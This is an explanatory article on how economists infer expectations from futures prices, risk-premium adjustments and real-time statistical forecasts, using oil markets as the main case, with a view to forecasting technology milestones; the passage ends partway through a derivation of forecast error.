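# How to measure what people expect of future technology milestones when no liquid market exists

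## What it means to measure an expectation

An expectation is what a person or group believes at a stated date about a future quantity or event, given what they know then. Economists measure expectations because decisions depend on them. A household choosing a car and an oil company deciding whether to drill both act on some view of the future price of oil, and explaining their decisions later requires finding out what that view was. Similarly, whether the arrival of a new technological capability counts as a surprise depends on what people expected beforehand. Oil has decades of data and a large futures market, in which traders agree today on a price for later delivery, but most technology milestones (defined technical achievements whose date of arrival is uncertain) have neither.

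Even for oil, the question of what people expected has more than one answer. In *Forty Years of Oil Price Fluctuations*, Baumeister and Kilian (2016) constructed expectations for four groups. For policymakers, they used the unadjusted futures price because the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and many central banks do so. For financial markets, they started with the futures price and subtracted an estimate of the risk premium, the part of the price that pays traders for bearing risk. For economists, they used a vector autoregression, a statistical model that forecasts several variables from the past values of all of them. The variables were the oil price, world oil production, world economic activity and oil inventories. For consumers, they used a rule of thumb, the current oil price plus expected inflation.

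A group's surprise, or "shock", is the gap between what it expected and what happened. West Texas Intermediate, a US grade of crude oil, fell from $134 a barrel in June 2008 to $39 in February 2009. For the last quarter of 2008, Baumeister and Kilian put the surprise at −79% for consumers, −77% for policymakers, −73% for financial markets and −45% for the economists' model. In the last quarter of 2014, during another slump, it was between −26% and −28% for the first three and −10% for the model. They conclude that a surprise exists only relative to somebody's expectation.

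The numbers support this unevenly. Consumers and traders differed by only six points in 2008, and both were badly wrong. The model differed widely from everyone else. Baumeister and Kilian estimated it on their full sample, which includes data from after the crash, so it had an advantage that no economist had in 2008. The consumer series is also a stand-in, because no survey recorded what US households expected of oil prices. Baumeister and Kilian borrowed the rule from research on how households forecast gasoline prices.

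A surprise also differs from a change, because a very large change can consist of many small surprises in the same direction. The oil price rose from $28 to $134 between mid-2003 and mid-2008, the most persistent surge in the modern record, but no quarterly surprise from the second quarter of 2003 to the first quarter of 2008 exceeded one standard deviation of the shock series.

### The four parts of an expectation

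To be usable, a statement of an expectation must specify who held it, when they held it, what it was about and what form it took. *Why the oil price keeps surprising us* (Baumeister, 2016) quotes the IMF's October 2014 forecast that oil would average $99 a barrel in 2015. The holder, date and quantity are clear, but the form is less clear, because a single number could be the average of the outcomes the forecasters thought possible, the middle one or the most likely one.

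Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2006) point out in *Comparing the Point Predictions and Subjective Probability Distributions of Professional Forecasters* that surveys usually ask for a "best prediction" without defining "best". Two forecasters can therefore give different numbers when their beliefs are identical, or the same number when they disagree.

The differences are large for arrival dates because beliefs about them are usually lopsided. A milestone cannot arrive before today, but it can be delayed for a very long time. Consider a hypothetical forecaster who holds the following beliefs about a milestone.

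| Years until arrival | Probability | Probability of arrival by then | Years × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 10% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 0.9 |
| 5 | 20% | 60% | 1.0 |
| 10 | 20% | 80% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 10% | 90% | 2.0 |
| 40 | 10% | 100% | 4.0 |

The most likely date (the mode) is 3 years away. The median, the first date by which the probability of arrival reaches one half, is 5 years away. The mean, the sum of the last column, is 10.1 years. If the milestone arrives after 5 years, it is two years late by the mode, on time by the median and about five years early by the mean, even though all three describe the same forecaster's beliefs.

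Now suppose that the last 10% is assigned to "never" instead of year 40. The mode and the median stay the same, but the mean is no longer finite, because one of the terms in its sum is infinite. The mean can still be computed on the condition that the milestone arrives, and here it is 6.8 years, but this measures something different and gives a much earlier date. If "never" had more than half of the probability, there would be no median either.

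Something similar happens with ordinary economic data. Engelberg and colleagues studied the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly US poll that asks for the probability that inflation or growth will fall in each of ten ranges, the highest and lowest of them open-ended. In their example, a forecaster puts 40% on falling prices and 60% on inflation of 8% or more. That forecaster's median is above 8%, but the mean could be any number. Of the 3,173 probabilistic forecasts they studied, 363 left the mean without finite bounds, while every one of them bounded the median. A questionnaire option such as "later than 2100, or never" is also an open-ended range, which is a good reason to report medians for arrival dates.

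It is better still to record the whole distribution, or at least the probability of arrival by each of several dates (in the table, 60% within five years and 80% within ten). A single number also doesn't show how unsure the person who gave it was. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, argued more generally for collecting subjective probabilities instead of following the usual practice of assuming what people believe.

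### Belief, best forecast and outcome

People often confuse three things: what a group believed, the best forecast anyone could have made at the time, and what happened. All three differed in the oil slump of 2014. Between June and December, the price of Brent crude, a proxy for the world oil price, fell by $49. Consumers, policymakers and financial markets had not anticipated the slump, so their belief was roughly "no large fall". Baumeister and Kilian estimate that $27 of the fall was predictable in June, from a weakening world economy and from growth in oil production that had already taken place. The other $22 came from events in the second half of the year. The best forecast, a fall of $27, is a later reconstruction, and it is uncertain whether anyone could have produced it in June 2014.

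Economists often treat the first two as the same. Under the assumption of rational expectations, people's beliefs are correct given the information they have, so a good enough model of the economy also describes what people think. Manski (2017), in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*, accepts that this assumption is convenient but doubts that it is true. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage, who defended it early on, compared people to an expert pool player who predicts where the ball will go without knowing any physics. Manski replies that the pool player has a stable table and thousands of practice shots, while a teenager deciding whether to stay in school has no such stability or practice. Labour economists have far more data than the teenager and still disagree about what schooling is worth.

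A researcher's purpose determines which of the three they need. Someone planning for the future needs the best forecast, while someone explaining a past decision needs to know what the person who made it believed, however inaccurate that belief was. Baumeister ranks the four oil measures by accuracy, with the economists' model first and consumers' expectations last by a wide margin, but points out that consumers' expectations are the ones to use for understanding which car a consumer bought. An accurate forecast therefore may not measure what anyone actually expected.

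Evidence about expectations comes from three sources. Prices reflect what traders were willing to stake money on, but *Measuring Market Expectations* explains that one has to correct them for risk premia before reading them as expectations. Statistical forecasts show what past data implied at a given date, and they represent people's beliefs only to the extent that people reasoned from the same data in a similar way. Surveys ask people directly, but the answers depend on who replies and how the question is worded.

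### Yardsticks

Judging any of these as forecasts requires a benchmark, usually the no-change forecast, which assumes that the future value will equal today's. It takes no skill, so a method that cannot beat it adds no information beyond today's price. Beating it is harder than it sounds. Alquist and Kilian (2010) compared oil price forecasts over 1991–2007 at horizons of one to twelve months, and the no-change forecast tended to beat the other econometric models and beat professional surveys by a wide margin. In Baumeister's later ranking, however, a newer model did much better than the consumers' rule, which is a no-change forecast with inflation added.

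The usual measure of accuracy is the mean squared prediction error (MSPE), the average of the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes. Suppose a price starts at $50 and goes to $54, $52 and $58 over the next three months, and a rival method had forecast $52, $55 and $54.

- No-change forecast: (54 − 50)² + (52 − 54)² + (58 − 52)² = 56, and 56 / 3 = 18.7
- Rival forecast: (54 − 52)² + (52 − 55)² + (58 − 54)² = 29, and 29 / 3 = 9.7
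- Ratio of rival to no-change: 9.7 / 18.7 = 0.52

A ratio below 1 means the rival did better. Some studies take square roots first, which brings the errors back into dollars. The Federal Reserve (2026) does this when it compares futures prices for twelve commodities with simpler forecasts. In the example, the ratio would then be 0.72. Squaring gives large misses heavy weight. The single $6 error accounts for nearly two thirds of the no-change total, so one crash in the sample can decide which method scores better.

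MSPE suits forecasts of a quantity. The corresponding check for probabilities is calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives 70% to each of a hundred events, about seventy should happen. Calibration is only part of a good record. Where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

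### Why a milestone is harder than a price

All of these yardsticks rely on repetition, but a milestone happens only once. If it arrives in a year to which a forecaster gave 10%, the forecaster may have been wrong, or may have been right about something that happens one time in ten, and a single event is not enough to tell which. Baumeister and Kilian could compare monthly expectations from 1988 to 2014 with prices. For a milestone, the record of past errors has to come from other questions, and whether skill on those questions carries over is a matter of judgement. Forecasters face the same problem, because they cannot practise predicting the milestone as the pool player practises shots.

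The no-change forecast also loses most of its usefulness. Its nearest equivalent is "it has not happened yet, so it will not happen this year", which is correct every year until the milestone is reached. Until then, the evidence is also one-sided, because the only forecasts that can be graded are those whose dates have passed, and all of those were too early.

A milestone forecast also depends on what counts as reaching the milestone. An oil price is a published number, though analysts may change which one they use. After 2011 a local glut pulled West Texas Intermediate below the world price, and analysts moved to Brent. Milestones are much harder to define, because two people can watch the same demonstration and disagree about whether it meets the description. A forecast is therefore only as precise as its resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding whether and when the event has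 happened.

### What a liquid market supplies

A liquid market is one with enough trading that new information moves the price quickly and no single trader can keep it away from the common view. Suppose oil for delivery in a year trades at $50, and a trader learns something that makes $55 more likely. She buys, others with the same news buy too, and the price climbs until buying no longer looks worthwhile. A researcher who looks up that price gets a dated number, set by people who lose money when they are wrong, for a delivery that the contract defines exactly. The researcher can also compare years of earlier prices with what oil later sold for. As Baumeister notes, the price also reflects judgements that regressions capture badly, such as the political stability of the Middle East or the prospects for new oil discoveries. She adds that traders misread evidence and overreact to news, so a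 liquid market can still be inaccurate, and the 73% surprise of 2008 came from one of the most closely watched markets in the world.

When few people trade, the latest price may be days old, and one large order can move it. A trader who spots a mistake may not correct it because there is no one to trade with. Bloznelis (2025) studied one such market, Norwegian farmed salmon futures. Futures prices there were too low as forecasts of the later price, by a margin that grew at more than 10% per year of horizon. Simple benchmark forecasts had much less bias, and some were also more accurate. Thin trading may not be the only cause, because a risk premium can push a futures price below the expected price in a busy market too.

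When no contract covers a milestone, the researcher doesn't have even a biased price to correct. They have to decide whose beliefs to collect, define the milestone, record when each answer was given, and give people a reason to answer carefully.

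## Reading expectations from futures prices

The simplest way to read an expectation from a futures market is to treat the futures price as the expected price, as the IMF and many central banks do. If oil for delivery in a year trades at $80, they infer that the market expects oil to cost $80 in a year. Baumeister and Kilian (2016), in *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices*, say forecasters do this partly because it is convenient and partly to protect themselves, since nobody blames a forecaster for failing to beat the market.

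One argument for reading futures prices as expectations is that traders who care only about their average profit will keep buying as long as the futures price is below the price they expect. On this view, the futures price equals the expected spot price (the price for immediate delivery).

### Testing the claim

Nobody can observe the expectation directly, but the claim has a consequence that data can check. If the futures price is the expected price, today's percentage gap between the futures price and the spot price (the spread) should match, on average, the percentage change in the spot price that follows. Economists test this with an efficiency regression:

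(S₁ − S₀) / S₀ = α + β × (F − S₀) / S₀ + error

S₀ is today's spot price, F is today's futures price and S₁ is the spot price on the delivery date. If the claim is true, the intercept α is 0 and the slope β is 1. With oil at $50 and the futures price at $52, the spread is 4% and the predicted rise is also 4%. A positive intercept means prices tend to rise by more than the spread indicated. A slope of 0 means the spread has no predictive value.

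In *Measuring Market Expectations*, Baumeister ran this regression for five energy products and five base metals at horizons of 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, using data through 2018. The 12-month results follow.

| Commodity | Intercept | Slope | p-value for "intercept 0, slope 1" | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTI crude oil | 0.094 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Brent crude oil | 0.117 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
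| Gasoline | 0.140 | 1.34 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Heating oil | 0.092 | 0.98 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Natural gas | 0.033 | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.10 |
| Copper | 0.085 | −1.20 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| Lead | 0.118 | −0.95 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Nickel | 0.141 | 0.89 | 0.22 | −0.09 |
| Tin | 0.094 | −0.91 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Zinc | 0.077 | 1.28 | 0.33 | −0.03 |

The p-value is the probability of getting estimates at least this far from 0 and 1 if the claim were true. R² is the share of the variation in later price changes that the spread explains, and adjusted R² can be negative when the spread explains nothing. Taking all four horizons together, the regressions reject the claim for seven of the ten commodities, all except natural gas, nickel and zinc.

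For crude oil, the intercept causes the rejection. The slopes are not statistically distinguishable from 1, but the 12-month intercept for West Texas Intermediate (WTI) is 9.4%. If oil is at $50 and the futures price is $52, a spread of 4%, the regression predicts a rise of 12.6% (9.4% plus 0.81 times 4%), to about $56. Some of this may be due to the sample period, which has the long surge of 2003–2008 in the middle. The evidence against WTI futures is also moderate, with p-values between 0.03 and 0.09 across the four horizons.

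For oil, the spread has an R² of only 7%, so it removes very little of the uncertainty about the price. This doesn't show that the expectation was biased, because even a perfectly rational expectation leaves out news that arrives later. Passing the test also means little when the data are this noisy. Nickel passes at every horizon, although its estimated slope at 3 months is 0.06, which is much closer to 0 (no predictive value) than to 1.

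### Why risk aversion moves the price

The argument for reading the price directly assumed that traders care only about average profit. In practice an extra dollar is worth more to people in a recession, when they are short of money, than in a boom. Asset pricing theory represents this with a stochastic discount factor, M, which is the weight investors give to a dollar in each possible future. Since signing a futures contract costs nothing, its weighted payoff has to average zero:

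E[M × (S₁ − F)] = 0

F is already known today, so it can come out of the average:

E[M × S₁] = F × E[M]

The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two things move together. The left-hand side is therefore E[M] × E[S₁] + cov(M, S₁), and dividing by E[M] gives the futures pricing equation:

F = E[S₁] + cov(M, S₁) / E[M]

The last term is the risk premium. If investors valued a dollar equally in every outcome, M would be constant, the covariance would be zero, and the futures price would equal the expected price.

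Suppose oil will cost $103 if the economy booms and $63 if it slumps, and that both are equally likely. The expected price is $83. Investors give a dollar a weight of 0.85 in the boom and 1.15 in the slump, so the average weight is 1. The futures price is then 0.5 × 0.85 × 103 + 0.5 × 1.15 × 63 = $80. A buyer of this contract loses money in the slump, when losses hurt most, so they will only buy at a discount. The premium is the futures price minus the expected price, or 80 − 83 = −$3. A researcher who knows the premium can subtract it from the futures price to recover the expected price, 80 − (−3) = $83.

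A futures price can also be higher than the price traders expect. If a war cuts off supply and damages the economy, oil becomes expensive in bad times, so an oil futures contract works as insurance and traders will pay extra for it. The same reasoning applies to any contract that pays out in unusually good or bad times, including contracts on AI events.

In *Risk Premia in Crude Oil Futures Prices* (2014), Hamilton and Wu explain the premium as the expected profit arbitrageurs receive for taking the other side of trades with participants who use futures to protect themselves against price changes. They found that buyers of oil futures received less compensation on average after 2005. They consider this consistent with the growth of index funds, which invest in commodity futures, relative to commercial hedging.

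A premium that was always the same percentage would be harmless, because it would only shift the intercept of the efficiency regression and anyone could subtract it. A premium that changes over time also affects the slope, because the spread then moves when expectations have not. *Measuring Market Expectations* gives a formula for this, which, leaving aside systematic mistakes by traders, is

β = 1 − σ(σ + ρ) / (1 + σ² + 2ρσ)

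where σ is the variability of the premium relative to that of the expected price change and ρ is the correlation between them. If the two vary equally and independently (σ = 1, ρ = 0), the slope is 0.5. But if σ is 0.5 and ρ is −0.5, the slope is exactly 1, even though the premium varies considerably. The slopes near 1 for crude oil therefore don't show that its premium is constant.

### Two ways to estimate the premium

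Return regressions look for information that predicts the profit on a futures contract. The researcher collects past contracts and regresses the payoff of each, as a percentage of its futures price, on variables that traders could see when they signed:

(S₁ − F) / F = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + error

The method treats the fitted value, which is the predictable part of the payoff, as the reward for bearing risk. If the fitted value is 3.75% when the futures price is $80, the implied expected price is $80 × 1.0375 = $83, and the premium is again −$3.

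The hard part is choosing the variables. Researchers have tried stock returns, interest rates, the gap between yields on risky and safe bonds, factory capacity utilisation, oil inventories and hedging pressure (the net amount that commercial traders have sold, relative to all open positions). Theory does little to narrow the list, because in principle anything that affects how investors value a dollar belongs on it.

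Term structure models don't require this choice because they use only futures prices. In Hamilton and Wu's model, a few hidden factors drive the prices of contracts with many delivery dates. These factors change from week to week according to a simple statistical rule. The model also rules out arbitrage, a riskless profit from trading one contract against another, so a single set of parameters has to fit all the delivery dates.

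If traders were indifferent to risk, the price of a contract for a fixed delivery date would have no predictable drift as that date approached. The model attributes any predictable drift to compensation for risk and estimates how that compensation varies with the factors. The researcher then sets the compensation to zero and calculates what the futures prices would have been. The premium is the observed price minus the calculated one. A disadvantage is that the hidden factors have no obvious economic meaning, whereas a return regression shows which variable predicted the payoff.

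### Choosing among 25 estimates

The methods give very different estimates. *Measuring Market Expectations* compares 25 models of the premium in 12-month WTI futures. Before 2004 their estimates are small and broadly similar, between −$8 and $1. After 2005 they differ by as much as $55 in a single month. For July 2008 they range from −$28 to $27, and for June 2014 from −$10 to $43. Both months came just before a collapse in the oil price, so the estimates differ most on the dates when a researcher would most like to know what traders expected.

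Baumeister and Kilian proposed a way to choose, which works as follows.

1. Among all forecasts that use the same information, the conditional expectation (the average outcome given that information) has the lowest mean squared prediction error (MSPE).
2. If traders are rational, what they expect is the conditional expectation.
3. The futures price minus the true premium is what traders expect, so it must have the lowest MSPE.
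4. An estimated premium that makes the adjusted price less accurate than the raw futures price must therefore be wrong, and the researcher discards it.
5. Of the remaining estimates, the researcher keeps the one whose adjusted price has the lowest MSPE.

The two-outcome example shows why the first step holds. A forecast of $83 misses by $20 whether oil ends at $103 or $63, so its MSPE is 400. A forecast of $80 misses by $23 or $17, so its MSPE is (529 + 289) / 2 = 409. The extra 9 is the square of the $3 gap between the forecast and the true average. Any other gap would likewise add its square to the MSPE.

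The next table gives the MSPE of several measures from August 1997 to December 2018, divided by the MSPE of the no-change forecast. The figures are from *Measuring Market Expectations*. The only predictor in the regression on the spread is the current gap between futures and spot prices. The best regression on economic variables combines interest rates, the spread, an imbalance measure for the futures market and an index of US economic activity.

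| Measure of the expected price | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Futures price, unadjusted | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Adjusted by a regression on the spread | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.99 |
| Adjusted by the best regression on economic variables | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Adjusted by the Hamilton-Wu model | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.70 |

The Hamilton-Wu model's mean squared prediction error is 17% lower than the no-change forecast's at 6 months, 24% lower at 9 months and 30% lower at 12 months. Because these errors are squared, the 12-month reduction means the typical error in dollars falls by only about 16% (√0.70 ≈ 0.84). Using data to 2014, Baumeister also reports in *What does the market think?* that the model correctly predicted the direction of the price change 61% to 68% of the time, depending on the horizon.

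Only four of the 25 models beat the unadjusted futures price at all four horizons. Adjusting the price with a badly estimated premium is worse than leaving it unadjusted, as happens with the regression on the spread, a traditional method in commodity research.

### Whose expectation is it?

The procedure's weak point is its second step, the ranking. It identifies the most accurate adjusted price, but that price is the market's expectation only if the market's beliefs were as accurate as the available information allowed.

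Suppose every trader mistakenly expects oil to cost $80 and none demands a reward for risk. The futures price is $80, but the information available at the time supported a forecast of $83. Contracts like this one will earn their buyers $3 on average. A regression with the right variables will count that gain as a premium of −$3, and the model will rank higher because $83 is the more accurate forecast. The researcher then reports a market expectation of $83, which no trader held. With only prices and outcomes, the researcher cannot distinguish this case from the earlier one, in which traders expected $83 and wanted a $3 discount.

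In an earlier version of the paper, *A General Approach to Recovering Market Expectations from Futures Prices* (2015), Baumeister and Kilian name two explanations for predictable errors besides the premium. Traders may need time to learn that the market has changed, or they may allow for an unlikely disaster that doesn't happen during the period studied, which economists call a peso problem. Baumeister and Kilian set both aside, but they don't claim that the premium accounts for all of the errors.

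The choice of explanation matters a great deal for the oil price surge of 2003–2008. Futures prices for later delivery stayed close to or below the spot price while oil kept rising, so they were repeatedly too low. In the Hamilton-Wu model, the 12-month premium averaged −$12 between January 2003 and January 2008. Baumeister and Kilian conclude that traders expected higher prices and that the premium hid this expectation. But traders who were slow to recognise a lasting change in the market would have produced the same flat futures prices and repeated errors.

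The main defence in *Measuring Market Expectations* is a check on whether the implied expectations are plausible. Expectations for a year ahead should move more smoothly than the futures price, except in times of turmoil. The Hamilton-Wu expectation passes because its standard deviation is 15% lower than that of the 12-month futures price. The best regression in the table fails because its expectation is as volatile as the futures price.

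The check was most useful against a regression that Baumeister and Kilian built from 30 predictors. Its MSPE ratio at 12 months was 0.57, almost as good as the 0.54 of the Hamilton-Wu model in the same data. But its implied one-year expectation was $104 in October 2006, $64 in November 2007 and $111 in May 2008, and traders are unlikely to have changed their minds that drastically. In a simulation, adding 30 variables of pure noise was enough to lower the ratio by about 0.07 on average, and by as much as 0.38 when some of the noise was persistent, as economic data usually are. In the worst case, then, the model's true ratio was about 0.95.

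A second check compares the expectations with later prices. According to *Measuring Market Expectations*, the Hamilton-Wu model implies that in the summer of 2008 traders expected oil to fall by $22 over the next year from its peak of $133, but the price halved. In December 2008 they expected a recovery to nearly $60, and a year later oil cost a little over $70. In 2015 they expected a fairly quick return to about $60, which took until early 2018. Traders were mostly right about the direction of price changes and often wrong about their size, as one would expect of intelligent people who can't know the future.

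These checks are good at exposing models that fit noise, but they do much less to answer the objection about rationality. A competent forecaster's predictions would also be smooth and plausible given history, whether or not traders shared them. Distinguishing traders' beliefs from the best forecast requires evidence from outside the market, such as surveys, which researchers have also used to calculate premia.

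The estimates also rely on hindsight. They use the whole sample, so prices from 2015 affect the estimate of what traders expected in 2005. Baumeister and Kilian defend this by arguing that traders know their own beliefs and attitudes to risk, while researchers have to infer them and can do so better with more data. This is reasonable if the relationship between prices and premia is stable. But the Hamilton-Wu model needs a break in January 2005, which suggests the relationship wasn't entirely stable, and nobody could have known about the break at the time.

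Tests that use only the data available at each date have given changing results on whether adjusting the futures price makes it more accurate. In 2015, Baumeister and Kilian found that no adjusted price was systematically more accurate than the plain futures price, and they advised forecasters against adjusting. In the 2016 version, they estimated the Hamilton-Wu model only on data from 2005 onwards. Its adjusted price was more accurate than the futures price at 3, 6 and 9 months between January 2009 and June 2014, though they warned that this period was short. With six more years of data, *Measuring Market Expectations* found that the futures price was more accurate at every horizon. At 12 months, its ratio was 0.74, against 0.89 for the adjusted price. The adjusted price had been more accurate until the slump of 2014–2016 but lost its lead afterwards.

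For a forecast today, the unadjusted price therefore works better. For past beliefs, the Hamilton-Wu series is still the best-supported price-based measure, but the reversal is a reason to trust its premium less after 2014.

### Why the verdict on oil futures changed

The raw futures price did worse in the 1991–2007 sample in Alquist and Kilian's *What Do We Learn from the Price of Crude Oil Futures?* (2010), where it was less accurate than the no-change forecast at 1, 6, 9 and 12 months. Its ratio has fallen with each later sample, as the WTI figures show.

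| Evaluation period | Study | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 1991 – Feb 2007 | Alquist and Kilian | below 1 | above 1 | above 1 | above 1 |
| Jan 1992 – Jun 2014 | Baumeister and Kilian | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Aug 1997 – Dec 2018 | *Measuring Market Expectations* | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Jan 2009 – Jul 2020 | *Measuring Market Expectations* | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.74 |

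The rows are not independent tests because the periods overlap, and the studies build their monthly prices differently. Other researchers have seen the same shift. Pak (2018), in *Predicting crude oil prices*, closely reproduced the original results but found that the relative accuracy of the two forecasts changes with a longer sample. Garratt, Vahey and Zhang (2018), using data through 2017, found that a model using futures prices improved forecasts at longer horizons.

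Part of the explanation is that the early evidence against futures was weak. The differences in mean squared prediction error that Alquist and Kilian measured were not statistically significant. They traced the futures price's larger errors to the spread between futures and spot prices, which swings widely and for long periods. Firms that store oil can keep working when deliveries fail, and economists call the value of this protection the convenience yield. When people fear a shortage, they bid up oil that is available now, which raises the spot price relative to the futures price. The spread therefore reflects fear of shortages as well as expected price changes.

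The timing of the sample also mattered, because it ended in February 2007, in the middle of the surge. When oil rises steadily and futures prices are at or below the spot price, a forecast of no change misses by less than the futures price does. After 2008, several large price moves partly reversed, and traders often anticipated the direction of the reversal, which a no-change forecast cannot do.

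A smaller premium would also help futures prices predict well. In Baumeister and Kilian's Hamilton-Wu estimates, the 12-month premium averaged only −$2 from October 2008 to June 2014, so the unadjusted price was closer to the expectation on average than during the surge. *Measuring Market Expectations* also suggests that the accuracy of futures prices may depend on the size of the premium at the time. If so, the recent good record of futures prices could end when the premium changes again.

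None of this evidence extends beyond a year. Since 1999, exchanges have listed oil contracts of up to seven years, but Alquist and Kilian found very little trading in those longer than one year. People in the oil industry told them that one trader signing a couple of medium-term contracts could move the price by several dollars in a day. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, nevertheless cited the six-year contract in 2004 as a guide to long-term supply prices.

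### Interest rates and inflation

Federal funds futures offer a second test. Their payoff depends on the delivery month's average federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate that the Federal Reserve targets. According to *Measuring Market Expectations*, Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson (2007) compared several instruments and found that these futures best predicted the rate up to six months ahead. Piazzesi and Swanson (2008) then showed that these futures also carry a premium, which moves with the business cycle, and that adjusting for it reduced the forecast errors.

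Interest rate futures can also show how much news changed expectations, even when they are a poor guide to the level of those expectations. The premium changes little from one day to the next, so it largely cancels when a researcher subtracts yesterday's futures rate from today's. If the rate rises from 5.00% to 5.10% on the day of a Federal Reserve announcement, traders have raised their expectation by about 0.10 percentage points, whatever the premium was.

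Inflation futures have repeatedly failed to attract traders. An exchange introduced futures on the US consumer price index in 1985 and suspended them in 1987 for lack of interest. A second attempt lasted from 2004 to 2006, and a third, in 2013, collapsed before trading began. Economists instead mainly use the difference in yield between ordinary US government bonds and bonds that compensate holders for inflation. But inflation-linked bonds are harder to sell quickly, especially in a crisis, so investors want extra yield for holding them. The yield difference can therefore fall even when expected inflation has not changed.

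Hamilton (1992) asked whether people had anticipated the deflation of the Great Depression. The United States had no inflation-linked bonds during the Depression, so he used futures prices for agricultural commodities and converted the price changes they implied into expected changes in the general price level. The conversion depends on a stable relationship between commodity prices and consumer prices.

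## Using a statistical forecast as the expectation

If nobody recorded what people believed, a researcher can use a forecast from a statistical model instead. The researcher picks a past date, fits the model to the data that existed then, and treats its forecast as what an informed person would have expected. The economists' oil price expectations described earlier rest on this idea.

Using a statistical forecast in place of people's expectations assumes that they knew the data that went into the model, used that data in roughly the way the model does, and had no warning of a break in the trend that the data did not yet show. Suppose a government announces in March that a large oil field will open in June. Every trader hears about it, but a model fitted to production figures through February gives the same forecast as before. The gap between that forecast and the June price would look like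 a surprise, although traders had expected the new oil for months.

### Keeping hindsight out

The model may use only the data as they stood on the date in question, which economists call a vintage, because people can't have reasoned from figures that didn't exist yet. Cutting off a modern data series at the right month is not enough, because statistical agencies publish many figures late and then revise them. Today's figure for March 1995 may differ from the one forecasters had in April 1995.

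In *Real-Time Forecasts of the Real Price of Oil*, Baumeister and Kilian (2011) reconstructed the oil market data available in each month from 1991 to 2010, largely from back issues of a US government agency's energy review that had no electronic edition before 1996. The agency had revised its world oil production figures nine times on average, and some data series arrived up to six months late. Baumeister and Kilian filled the gaps with simple estimates that a forecaster could have made at the time, such as extending oil production at its average past growth rate.

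Revised data made the model look more accurate than it was. For the average price that US refiners paid for imported crude, the model's one-month-ahead MSPE was 33% below that of the no-change forecast with revised data, but only 25% below with the vintages. In a variant of the model, most of the difference came from the price series, which the government published with a delay and then revised. For WTI, whose price is available immediately and is not revised, the two kinds of data gave nearly the same results.

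Hindsight can also enter through the choice of model. Baumeister and Kilian re-estimated the coefficients every month from past data alone, but they took the model's design from a 2010 paper by Kilian and Murphy. A forecaster in 1992 had no such model. The forecasts therefore show what the data of 1992 implied under a 2010 model, which may not be what economists expected in 1992.

### How a vector autoregression works

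The model in question is a vector autoregression, which has a separate equation for each variable it forecasts. Here is a miniature version with invented coefficients:

next price change = 0.3 × price change + 0.5 × activity growth

next activity growth = 0.8 × activity growth − 0.1 × price change

If the oil price rose 2% this month and economic activity grew 4%, the forecasts for next month are a price rise of 0.3 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.6% and activity growth of 0.8 × 4 − 0.1 × 2 = 3.0%. The forecaster then feeds these results back in to get a further price rise of 0.3 × 2.6 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 2.3% in the second month. The forecaster can repeat this step to reach any horizon, but errors in the early steps carry over into the later ones.

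The real model uses the same four variables as the economists' expectations described earlier, with world economic activity measured by an index of shipping freight rates. One of the four, oil inventories, reflects some of people's expectations, because firms store more oil when they fear a shortage. With twelve months of history for each variable, every equation has 4 × 12 + 1 = 49 coefficients. A model with that many coefficients, estimated from a few hundred months of data, can easily fit noise.

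### The record for oil

Kilian's *Forecasting the Real Price of Oil* reports how well this model and futures prices forecast the refiners' price in real time between 1992 and 2010. Benmoussa, Ellwanger and Snudden's *The New Benchmark for Forecasts of the Real Price of Crude Oil* (2020) repeats the test for WTI with data to 2018. The table gives each method's MSPE relative to the no-change forecast.

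| Months ahead | Vector autoregression, 1992–2010 | Futures, 1992–2010 | Vector autoregression, 1992–2018 | Futures, 1992–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.04 | 0.96 |
| 9 | 1.02 | 0.97 | – | – |
| 12 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.11 | 0.85 |
| 24 | – | – | 1.06 | 0.82 |

In the earlier period, the vector autoregression clearly beat both other forecasts up to three months ahead, but at horizons of five to eight quarters it did 6% to 15% worse than the no-change forecast. Much of its short-term advantage came from 2008–2010, when oil prices swung sharply. Like the no-change forecast, a close variant of the model forecast too low a price in early 2008 and too high a price later that year, but its errors were smaller because it got the direction right.

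The advantage disappears when the data extend to 2018. Part of the difference comes from the switch to WTI, for which the gains were smaller from the start. Benmoussa and colleagues also found that the model's performance deteriorated between 2010 and 2014.

Their more basic objection concerns the benchmark. Economists usually work with monthly average prices, so "no change" means that next month's average will equal this month's. Suppose oil trades at $50 for the first half of a month and $60 for the second. The average is $55, but anyone who looks at the price on the last day would guess $60 for next month. The conventional benchmark leaves out information that everybody has, so a model can beat it without any insight into the oil market.

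The size of this effect follows from a short calculation. Assume that daily price changes are unpredictable with variance σ², and that a month has n trading days. If the forecast for next month's average is today's closing price, the expected squared error is

(n + 1)(2n + 1) / 6n × σ²

If the forecast is this month's average, the error grows by

(n − 1)(2n − 1) / 6n × σ²

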